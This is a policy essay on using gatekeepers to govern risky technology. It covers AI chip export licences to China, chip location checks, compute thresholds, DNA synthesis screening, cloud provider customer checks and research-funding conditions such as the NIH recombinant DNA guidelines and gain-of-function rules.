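Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who abroad may receive sensitive American technology. In October 2022 it began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to China. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for the Chinese market that stayed just under the limits, and BIS rewrote the limits a year later to cover them. Chipmakers can design around a fixed limit on a chip's specifications, much as AI developers can design around a compute threshold.

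In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is as fast as an H100 but has more memory, to approved Chinese customers. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) quotes conditions from BIS, including that the Chinese buyer have export compliance procedures, with checks on its own customers, and that an independent party test the chips in the United States. The first condition relies on the company that the controls are meant to restrain to police itself.

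Licensing records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish them. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter of the requested total (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026). Tencent received approval for 150,000, split between Nvidia and AMD, and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

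The approved chips would supply a great deal of the compute that the control is meant to deny. By the arithmetic above, if each worked like an H100, together they could carry out 27 training runs of $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days, and Tencent's 150,000 alone could finish one in under three weeks.

It is less clear how many of the approved chips reached China. The records mark the orders as approved but "not shipped", and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that none had shipped as of May. The records don't show whether any shipped later, and Nvidia's statement in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) that it has "since stopped shipping H200s to China" doesn't settle the question. So the approvals are good evidence of how willing the authority was to refuse, but not of how many chips China has.

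Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review of the approved exports. Nvidia replied that the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The committee also alleges that some of Nvidia's applications relied on companies that may be fronts for smuggling.

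Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, shows how the lever can fail even when no licence is involved. It was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, so nobody may send them controlled American goods without a licence.

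The listing came a year after the case had changed hands, and nobody can recall the chips that Megaspeed had already bought. The case is also a reason not to rely on a seller to police its own large customers, because Nvidia had a strong commercial incentive to believe what Megaspeed told it.

BIS has also had to close ways for Chinese companies to get chips without buying finished ones. These companies had been designing their own chips and paying foreign factories to make them, and the factories could largely decide whether an order needed a licence. A rule of 16 November 2026 requires American approval for any such chip above a set performance level. Korea JoongAng Daily, citing the Financial Times, reports that Samsung and TSMC then halted some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences. The same rule restricts Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres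 abroad.

The export controls have made chips harder to get in China, and efforts to evade the controls suggest that Chinese developers still need the chips. But gaps appeared wherever nobody had a duty to refuse, and the largest came from a decision by the licensing authority. The CDC has never faced comparable pressure to allow access to plague, because no company earns billions from selling it.

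### Checking where the chips are

Regulators know who holds a select agent and in which room, but they lose track of exported chips once a customer decides to move them. The proposed remedy is to make each chip confirm its location. The simplest method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives $t$ milliseconds after the server sends the number, the chip is at most $150t$ km away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km, which rules out mainland China.

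An owner can delay a chip's reply to a location check but cannot speed it up, so a chip in China cannot appear to be in Singapore as long as its key stays inside it. Someone who extracted the key could reply from anywhere. A chip kept offline does not reply, so the check's effectiveness depends on what happens when a chip fails to respond. A location check also cannot show what the chip is computing, which matters if the aim is to regulate training and not only to keep chips out of one country.

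The Chip Security Act would require checks of this kind on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The bill has become less strict since its first drafts. The Senate version, as introduced, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The text the House Rules Committee published in June 2026 gives it a year, and asks for a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

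That mechanism need not be in the chip. A draft definition from the House Rules Committee includes timed location checks, periodic on-site audits, and certificates from American companies that their chips are all accounted for. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections give an owner time to move chips in and out, and that any stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the first objection is sound, and the select agent rules support it by letting inspectors arrive without notice. Rehman also points out that a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it would be optional, whereas the rest of the select agent programme depends on such a register.

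By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Two other measures would be attached too. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, for at least 18 months according to Eastland, though Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that makes the ban permanent. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. The final text was not yet public, and neither chamber had voted on it.

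Nvidia has already moved in the same direction. An industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers (smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for government audits. The announcement weakens the claim that chips cannot be tracked. But it came days before Huang faced hostile senators, and a seller under investigation can drop a voluntary measure once the pressure eases. A rule from Congress would also cover only chips exported or moved after it takes effect, which leaves out most of those already abroad.

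### Whether counting operations will keep working

Suppose that a government could track every chip perfectly. It would still need to know how much computing deserves its attention, and the number is moving. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months over the previous decade, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If the required compute halves every $h$ months, the time until a given capability needs only a tenth as much is

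$$t = h \times \log_2 10 \approx 3.3h.$$

If the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in a little over two years. A model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today could then be matched with $10^{25}$, and the California and New York laws would not cover the new model's developer. Cheaper chips also let more developers cross $10^{26}$, so a fixed threshold can cover more companies while missing capabilities it originally covered.

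Another worry is that developers now make much of their progress outside the original training run. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was reaching its limits. The best models had used around 15 trillion tokens, one estimate put the world's total stock of text at 300 trillion, and companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. If gains came from "reasoning" methods instead, Caputo expected thresholds and chip controls to become less effective and many more companies to reach the frontier.

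Developers may move work from one stage of training to another, which drafters can partly address by defining the computing total broadly. The American laws count later training towards the total, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also count computing that generates training data. Verifying the total is harder, because the extra work may be spread over many smaller jobs.

Compute spent on running a finished model is a more serious gap. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the thresholds in force do not cover it. A developer can have a model attempt a problem many times, or reason for longer, and get results that would otherwise require a larger model. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs $10^{26}$ training operations might need only $10^{24}$ if the developer makes up the difference at the time of use. These figures are illustrative, not measured,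 but they help in working out who would benefit.

A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations. If the model has to attempt every answer 100 times to make up for the smaller training run, each answer takes about $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations. The developer saved $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations in training and would use that many again after about five billion answers. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, so its owner still needs an enormous number of chips. But 1,000 H100s could produce a million answers in about 14 hours. The gap therefore matters least for mass-market services and most for a company that keeps a model for its own research, or for anyone with one harmful project in mind.

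Researchers disagree about how much this undermines thresholds. Ansari cites Sara Hooker, who calls compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable. Pistillo and colleagues, whom Ansari also cites and largely agrees with, defend thresholds as a practical way to find the models worth examining, provided that capability tests and monitoring after release follow. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since a threshold can tolerate many errors if it only decides who must submit to testing, but not if it decides who may train at all.

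Chip controls hold up better than thresholds because pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering queries all use the same chips, so a developer that shifts effort between them still needs chips. Better algorithms weaken these controls, but they also help whoever has the most chips, so the largest developers should stay ahead of those who have been refused chips. Even so, those refused can do more each year with fewer chips, and if a danger depends on an absolute level of capability, keeping them a few years behind only delays it.

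Sastry and colleagues accept most of this. They recommend periodically reviewing which technologies are controlled, leaving small-scale computing alone, and using compute controls only where a risk justifies acting in advance. They also concede that some narrow models could be dangerous with little compute. A chip licence narrow enough to be tolerable would not cover a biological design tool trained on a few hundred chips. But someone with a design for a pathogen still needs the physical material, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse to make it.

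## Suppliers who must check their customers, and cloud providers

Companies that make DNA to order for scientists can check both the sequence and the buyer with information they already hold, because they need the sequence to make the DNA and an address to ship it to. Cloud providers, which rent out computers in their data centres, likewise have to know whom to bill and for how many chips. Governments have asked both kinds of supplier to check their customers, and the DNA companies have been doing it for longer.

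### Screening DNA orders

Software compares each DNA order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of the order matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack describes this routine from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, and adds that it costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale.

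The companies began doing this voluntarily. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening procedure. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government issued its own guidance in 2010 as a voluntary best practice and revised it in 2023.

The consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That figure measures capacity rather than the number of companies, and a buyer with a dangerous order needs only one company that doesn't check. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" and warns that a provider that skips screening may win the order. Kraakman thought a legal duty worthwhile under similar conditions, where suppliers have some reason to refuse bad customers but competition weakens it.

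Companies that do screen orders also miss dangerous ones. In a test published in 2024, researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could rewrite toxins so that screening software no longer recognised many of them. After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

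The biosecurity fund Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% applies to the companies that screen, a company picked at random would stop a dangerous order about 72% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.9$). A buyer who could try three companies without consequences would succeed 63% of the time. This explains why the fund also wants "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a bad actor can't work out which suppliers would let an order through.

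### Rules that bind the buyer

The first American rule on DNA screening with any force applied to buyers. Under the framework that the White House science office issued in April 2024, researchers with federal life-science grants could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that screened orders (*2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, hosted by ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency). Suppliers certified their own compliance. *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that this left dangerous gaps, and called for audits and test orders to check how suppliers screen customers as well as sequences.

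In May 2025 President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether a replacement existed. The old timetable called for a stricter standard from 13 October 2026, requiring suppliers to catch sequences by what they do as well as what they resemble. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted eleven days before that date that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

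The replacement came on 5 November 2026, a year and a half after the order. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's reporting, researchers with federal money must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from government-approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, with the last starting in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

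Other biosecurity researchers quoted in the same report pointed to gaps:

- The policy covers only researchers with federal funding, and only in the United States.
- It requires screening only of sequences at least 50 base pairs long, so Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects that a determined buyer could spread an order over many short pieces.
- It applies only to new benchtop machines. The government encourages makers to buy back or exchange the ones already in laboratories but does not require it.
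- The National Institute of Standards and Technology must run the scheme, and Endy doubts that it will get the money in time.

A company that pays for its own research can therefore still order from a supplier that checks nothing, much as Facebook could run its experiment outside the Common Rule. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should close this gap. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill introduced in 2026, would require suppliers to run these checks for every customer.

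Esvelt hopes that suppliers will extend their checks to everyone. Hopkins (2026) similarly argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that suppliers in other countries may start screening to keep access to the American market. Both outcomes are plausible for large suppliers, since a company that already screens grant holders' orders can screen its other orders with the same software at little extra cost. A small supplier with no grant holders among its customers has no such reason to screen.

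Benchtop DNA synthesisers are a harder problem, because a laboratory that makes its own DNA has no supplier that could refuse the order. Similarly, an AI developer with its own data centre has no cloud provider that could refuse to supply computing power.

### What cloud providers could be asked to do

Cloud providers appeal to regulators because, unlike chip sellers, they can stop the service on any day of a training run. Heim and colleagues describe four roles for companies that supply compute to AI developers:

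- Securing: protecting customers' models and data from theft, including the weights of a trained model.
- Keeping records: noting who each customer is and how much compute it has used, so that an authority can trace an incident afterwards or check for unreported runs.
- Verifying: confirming a customer's identity and checking some of what it has told the authorities, such as whether a run crossed a legal threshold.
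- Enforcing: limiting or cutting off a customer that breaks the rules, for instance one that has no licence where the law requires one.

A law that requires providers to keep records can separately require them to report to the government. In Kraakman's terms, a provider that reports is a whistleblower and one that cuts customers off is a bouncer. Most existing proposals would require providers to report but not to cut customers off.

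President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to American customers who use compute at frontier scale, because it would otherwise miss dangerous models those customers trained.

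Congress has considered a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Gammack's complaint about DNA companies would apply here too, because careful providers would bear the cost while careless ones kept their customers.

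### What a provider can learn without reading customers' data

A cloud provider can use an invoice alone to calculate the most computation a customer could have used in a training run. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. One H100 performs at most about $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour at 16-bit precision, so the customer cannot have performed more than $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. At 40% of peak speed, it would have performed about $10^{25}$. The provider can tell that the customer may have crossed the European threshold but is well below the American one. The limit doubles if the customer worked at 8-bit precision.

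Providers can also tell roughly what kind of work the chips are doing. In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange results and run at a steady rate for weeks. Answering users' questions takes small groups of chips that hardly communicate with each other, and the load rises and falls with the time of day. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use technical data like this to distinguish large-scale training from running finished models, and to count the compute each used.

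Without access to the customer's code and data, however, a provider cannot learn what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which hardware certifies a fact about a computing job without revealing the rest, will eventually let customers prove such things. For now, a provider can help enforce rules about how much a customer computes, but not about what the customer trains a model to do.

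Cloud providers may also miss training for two other reasons. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model many times and then adjusting it, so much of the work looks like answering questions. A developer that splits its work evenly among three providers also shows each of them only a third of the total. Keeping one pretraining run going across separate clouds is difficult, but splitting up reinforcement learning or the production of training data is much easier. Enforcing a rule that counts operations would require someone to add up the providers' records.

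In 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's content, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and switched off some of the unit's services. So a provider can use its business records to enforce its terms, even against a government. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had told it where to look, and the Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

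### The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

One American rule now makes chip sellers and data centres check who is renting the chips. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been renting them in other countries, and the US export agency had said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing was not an export (Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). Section 744.24 of the export regulations, in force since 19 November 2026, changes that (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)).

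Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 334 of its B200s would exceed the limit.

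TPP counts bits as well as operations, so at 16 bits 12,000,000 TPP is $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second, whichever chips supply it. At 40% of that peak, a run of $10^{25}$ operations takes

$$\frac{10^{25}}{0.4 \times 7.5 \times 10^{17}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 386 \text{ days}.$$

A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take more than ten years. Even at full speed, which no training run achieves, $10^{25}$ operations would take 154 days. A Chinese developer that rents just under the limit at one site therefore cannot train anything near the frontier in a useful time. It could still do a run as large as the final one for V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported that this run took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which compute as fast as H100s, so it would take about five months on 750 chips.

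The limit applies to "linked data centers" together because a customer might split its rental among several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites count as linked if a network lets them share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. If a developer connected several rented sites for a single run, they would probably count as linked, though their separate operators might not realise it. Ten unconnected rentals of 700 chips each, used for smaller jobs, probably would not meet the definition.

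In export law, a seller that is aware of a high probability of a forbidden use counts as knowing about it, and this rule adds to that definition. A chip seller must be able to show what checks the data centre makes on its own customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A seller that fails to ask is therefore worse off than one that asks, whereas the 1990s court cases over online defamation favoured the company that did not review the content it carried. Drafters of other customer-check rules could copy this approach.

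The checks must cover both direct and indirect ownership. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Chinese. The agency wrote the requirement broadly so that companies could not escape it by restructuring. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer from elsewhere that uses the chips to train or supply models for a company in one of the listed countries.

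The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting to a Chinese company two years after buying its chips, its operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already renting above the limit before the rule appeared have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for each user, are exempt if the customer uses the computing for nothing else and the seller reports the arrangement. Software that generates new content does not qualify. A seller could hardly confirm how a customer uses the computing from billing records, since training a recommender and training a chatbot can look alike from outside.

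The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so it does not apply to American developers. OpenAI or Meta can rent any number of chips anywhere without triggering it. National Law Review notes that it does not cover data centres inside the United States either, because nobody has exported the chips in them. As written, the rule would not apply to a Chinese company that rented 10,000 chips in Virginia.

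### Doubts about the legal authority

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security power over exports of goods, software and technology, but a company that rents out computing time ships none of these to its customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. The bill has not been enacted.

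This objection is stronger against the rule's treatment of data centres that already have their chips than against its limits on exports. Refusing to let chips leave the country because of what the buyer will do with them is ordinary export control, which the agency has long practised. For chips already in data centres, the agency relies on the regulations' definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's use, and argues that renting to a Chinese company is such a change. The definition gives this argument some support, but the agency has to explain why it advised for years that renting out computing power was outside its rules. WilmerHale also observes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

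The agency also asserts that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing, and it invites companies that broke the rule to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

Companies may find it hard to bring such arguments to court, because the 2018 export control act exempts the agency from most of the statute firms usually use to challenge regulations. A court might not have to decide the matter until the government penalises someone. In the meantime, a data centre operator that wants more American chips has good reason to comply, because the agency can refuse the next shipment even if it would have lost a case over the last one.

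Willingness to enforce the rule may be the larger problem. The agency announced that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that officials disagreed over whether to issue it. The agency will decide licence applications case by case, and it recently approved nearly 880,000 chips for China.

### Who owns the data centres

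All of this assumes that someone other than the developer controls the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) hold well over half of the world's AI computing power, with Google holding the most. Several of these companies also train frontier models, and some own part of another company that does.

| Developer | Where its computing comes from | Outsider who could cut off a training run |
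|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own data centres, largely with chips it designs | No cloud provider |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres, with some rented capacity | No cloud provider, for most of its work |
| xAI | Mainly data centres it built around Memphis | No cloud provider, for most of its work |
| OpenAI | Mostly rented, from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and others | Its providers, one of which held about 27% of the company after its October 2025 restructuring |
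| Anthropic | Mostly rented, from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with plans for its own sites | Its providers, all three of which have invested in it |

A law requiring cloud providers to check their customers would leave Google, Meta and xAI to check themselves. Heim and colleagues define compute providers to include firms that supply only themselves, so that a developer could not escape the duty by describing its use as internal. That closes the legal gap, but in practice it reduces the duty to self-reporting, because the same company does the checking and is checked. Chip sellers could refuse to sell Meta or xAI new chips but have no control over those already installed, and Google doesn't depend on Nvidia for most of its training.

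OpenAI and Anthropic have cloud providers that could refuse to serve them, but those providers would lose a great deal of money by refusing, so the small fines that deter an ordinary supplier would not be enough. If a provider makes $2 billion a year from one developer and puts its chance of being caught at 20%, a fine must exceed $10 billion for refusing to be more profitable. A provider that also owns shares in the developer would lose money on those too. OpenAI promised in 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and few companies would willingly police a customer of that size.

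The opposite danger is that a provider refuses a customer for the wrong reasons. Google sells computing to Anthropic and competes with it, and Microsoft and Amazon build their own models. A duty to check customers would give them a reason to ask how large a rival's next training run will be, and an excuse to delay it. Limiting the duty to the few largest customers would not help much, because competitors would most like to know those customers' plans. Providers could send their records to the regulator and let it decide whether to refuse a customer, which would remove the excuse for delay.

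Developers also have some choice about whether to rent. A developer refused by one provider could not quickly find tens of thousands of spare chips elsewhere, because companies book capacity at that scale long in advance. But if every provider had to refuse it, it could build its own data centre. xAI says it installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, and Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for its own American data centres in November 2025. A strict rule that covered only rented computing would give developers another reason to own their hardware.

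The American laws on training let developers count their own operations, a weakness that provider records could still help with. If a company rents its chips, an authority could add up the chip-hours on its providers' invoices and compare the total with what the company declared. The providers would need only their existing accounts, and would not have to refuse any customer or read any code. Google has no such invoices for its own data centres, so checking its count would take inspectors or meters on site.

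## Conditions attached to money

A government that pays for research can set terms for it without passing a law on research. The researcher accepts the terms to get the grant, and the funder can stop paying if the researcher breaks them. The funder also receives a description of the work before it starts, whereas nobody outside Facebook had one for the company's 2012 experiment.

A condition on a project binds only the work that the grant pays for, so the same laboratory may do the forbidden experiment with other money. A condition on an institution covers all the relevant work there, whoever pays for it. Few American universities could manage without federal money, so the risk of losing it gives them good reason to police their professors.

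American courts allow funding conditions that cover a whole institution, within limits. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a whole university can lose federal money if its law school shuts out military recruiters. In 2013 it struck down a rule that made groups fighting AIDS abroad adopt a policy against prostitution to get federal grants. The government may decide how its money is spent, but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

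### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared they might create new diseases. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines for this "recombinant DNA" work in June 1976. The guidelines required each type of experiment to have a level of physical containment, such as sealed rooms, and a level of biological containment, meaning microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Each university needed a biosafety committee to apply the guidelines.

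Every institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research must follow the NIH Guidelines, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026). A professor doing such research with a private grant must therefore follow them if a colleague has an NIH grant for it. If the professor breaks them, NIH can cut off recombinant DNA money to the whole institution.

NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research in 1976, but not for work at companies such as Genentech, founded that year. In July, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to find ways to apply NIH's guidelines to all such research. Government lawyers advised that an executive order could not bind laboratories without federal money unless a statute already allowed it. A federal committee reviewed the laws on workplace safety, toxic substances, hazardous cargo and infectious disease,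 and concluded in March 1977 that the government needed a new law.

Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none. New evidence had weakened the case for them. Scientists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June concluded that the weakened *E. coli* strain used in most experiments was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Scientists who had earlier called for caution lobbied against a statute, which would be harder to relax than guidelines. The bills' supporters also disagreed over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Senator Edward Kennedy dropped his bill that autumn.

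*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), reports that most companies decided to follow the guidelines anyway. They had several reasons. A company that ignored the guidelines would have had a poor defence in court if something escaped, and might have revived the bills. Companies also recruited from universities where the guidelines were normal practice, and they would later need federal approval to sell their drugs. Eli Lilly, for example, sought NIH's clearance to grow insulin-producing bacteria in larger vats than the guidelines allowed. NIH also relaxed the guidelines repeatedly from 1978, which made them less burdensome to follow. It is hard to know how well companies would have complied if the guidelines had stayed burdensome, and nobody inspected those that claimed to comply.

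### How Cambridge bound everyone

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, set its own rules without waiting for Congress. When Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier DNA experiments, Mayor Alfred Vellucci led the opposition, and the city appointed a review board of residents. Its members included a physician and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and none had experience of biology research (Cambridge Day). The board heard 75 hours of testimony and decided unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's (The Harvard Crimson, *Testing ‘God’s Law’*). The council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*), and in February 1977 it passed almost all of the board's recommendations.

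Cambridge's recombinant DNA ordinance required anyone doing such work in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, a condition of NIH funding, whether or not they received that funding. It also added a few local requirements, such as a safety manual and compulsory training. In 1981 the council extended the ordinance to large-scale commercial work, with annual inspections, and made the firms pay for a professional enforcement staff (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). The current version, the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), still makes permit holders share the cost of the staff and consultants who oversee them.

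Companies still came to Cambridge, including Biogen, which opened a laboratory there in 1982. *From Controversy to Cure*, a journalist's account, credits the early rules with attracting it. The rules' influence is hard to judge, because one of Biogen's founders, Phillip Sharp, worked at MIT and the company had good reason to be near him. The case does show that a binding rule need not drive an industry away from a place that has something else it wants. A company that disliked the rule could have moved to another town, although neighbouring Newton adopted a similar permit system. Cambridge, with Harvard and MIT, could take the risk of companies leaving more easily than a state that hopes to attract data centres.

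### Embryo research in two countries

The United States and the United Kingdom chose different levers for research on human embryos. Since 1996, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which Congress attaches to the health department's annual budget, has barred the department from paying for research that creates human embryos, destroys them or exposes them to more than slight risk. The British Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 requires a licence from a national authority for embryo research.

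| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule controls | Health department money | Creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body |
| Who must obey | Recipients, for the work that the money supports | Everyone |
| Time limit on growing embryos | None in federal law | 14 days |
| Sanction | Loss of federal money | Up to two years in prison for working without a licence, and up to ten for passing the time limit |

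American scientists continued embryo research with private money. In 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin became the first to derive stem cells from human embryos, using funds from the company Geron in a laboratory without federally funded equipment. The university held large federal grants throughout, but Dickey-Wicker applies to individual projects, not whole universities. In Britain, Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute needed a licence to edit the genes of embryos, as a company would have, and received it in 2016.

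So a narrow funding ban moves research to private laboratories, while a licence covers them too. It is harder to show that the licence changed how British scientists behaved. In 2016 a team in Britain and another at Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos alive for about 13 days, far longer than anyone had before. Both stopped before day 14, the British team because it had to and the American team because it was following a professional guideline that did not have the force of federal law.

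Comparing the United States with Britain also doesn't show which had the better policy, because they wanted different things. The Dickey-Wicker amendment at least stopped taxpayers from paying for research its supporters considered wrong. Britain wanted to permit the research under supervision. Its licences were easier to enforce because it had a national health service, a single legislature and licensed clinics that supplied nearly all the embryos. American regulation of fertility clinics is much looser, and some states ban embryo research altogether.

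### Pathogen research without federal money

The United States now applies a much broader condition to "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a germ or toxin more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or resist drugs. In May 2025 President Trump issued an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that told agencies to stop paying for some of this research abroad and to suspend it at home. The order also called for a strategy within 180 days to limit such research where no federal money is involved, and for a proposal for legislation if the government lacked the powers to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier policies had not covered privately funded work.

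The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline projects to an independent review body. The ban does not cover privately funded research, but an institution that takes federal life-science money must check all its life-science research, whoever pays for it, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous privately funded projects to its main federal funder each year. These rules also apply to companies, so a drug company with one federal life-science grant must check its entire life-science portfolio.

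An institution that depends on grants faces severe penalties for breaking the rules. It can lose its current funding and become ineligible for up to five years. A university that receives $300 million a year in federal life-science money could lose $1.5 billion over that period. Recipients must also agree that compliance is "material" to payment, which makes it easier to sue them under the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtained money by a false claim. It also lets insiders bring the case and keep a share, usually 15% to 30%, which gives laboratory technicians a financial reason to report violations that an inspector would miss.

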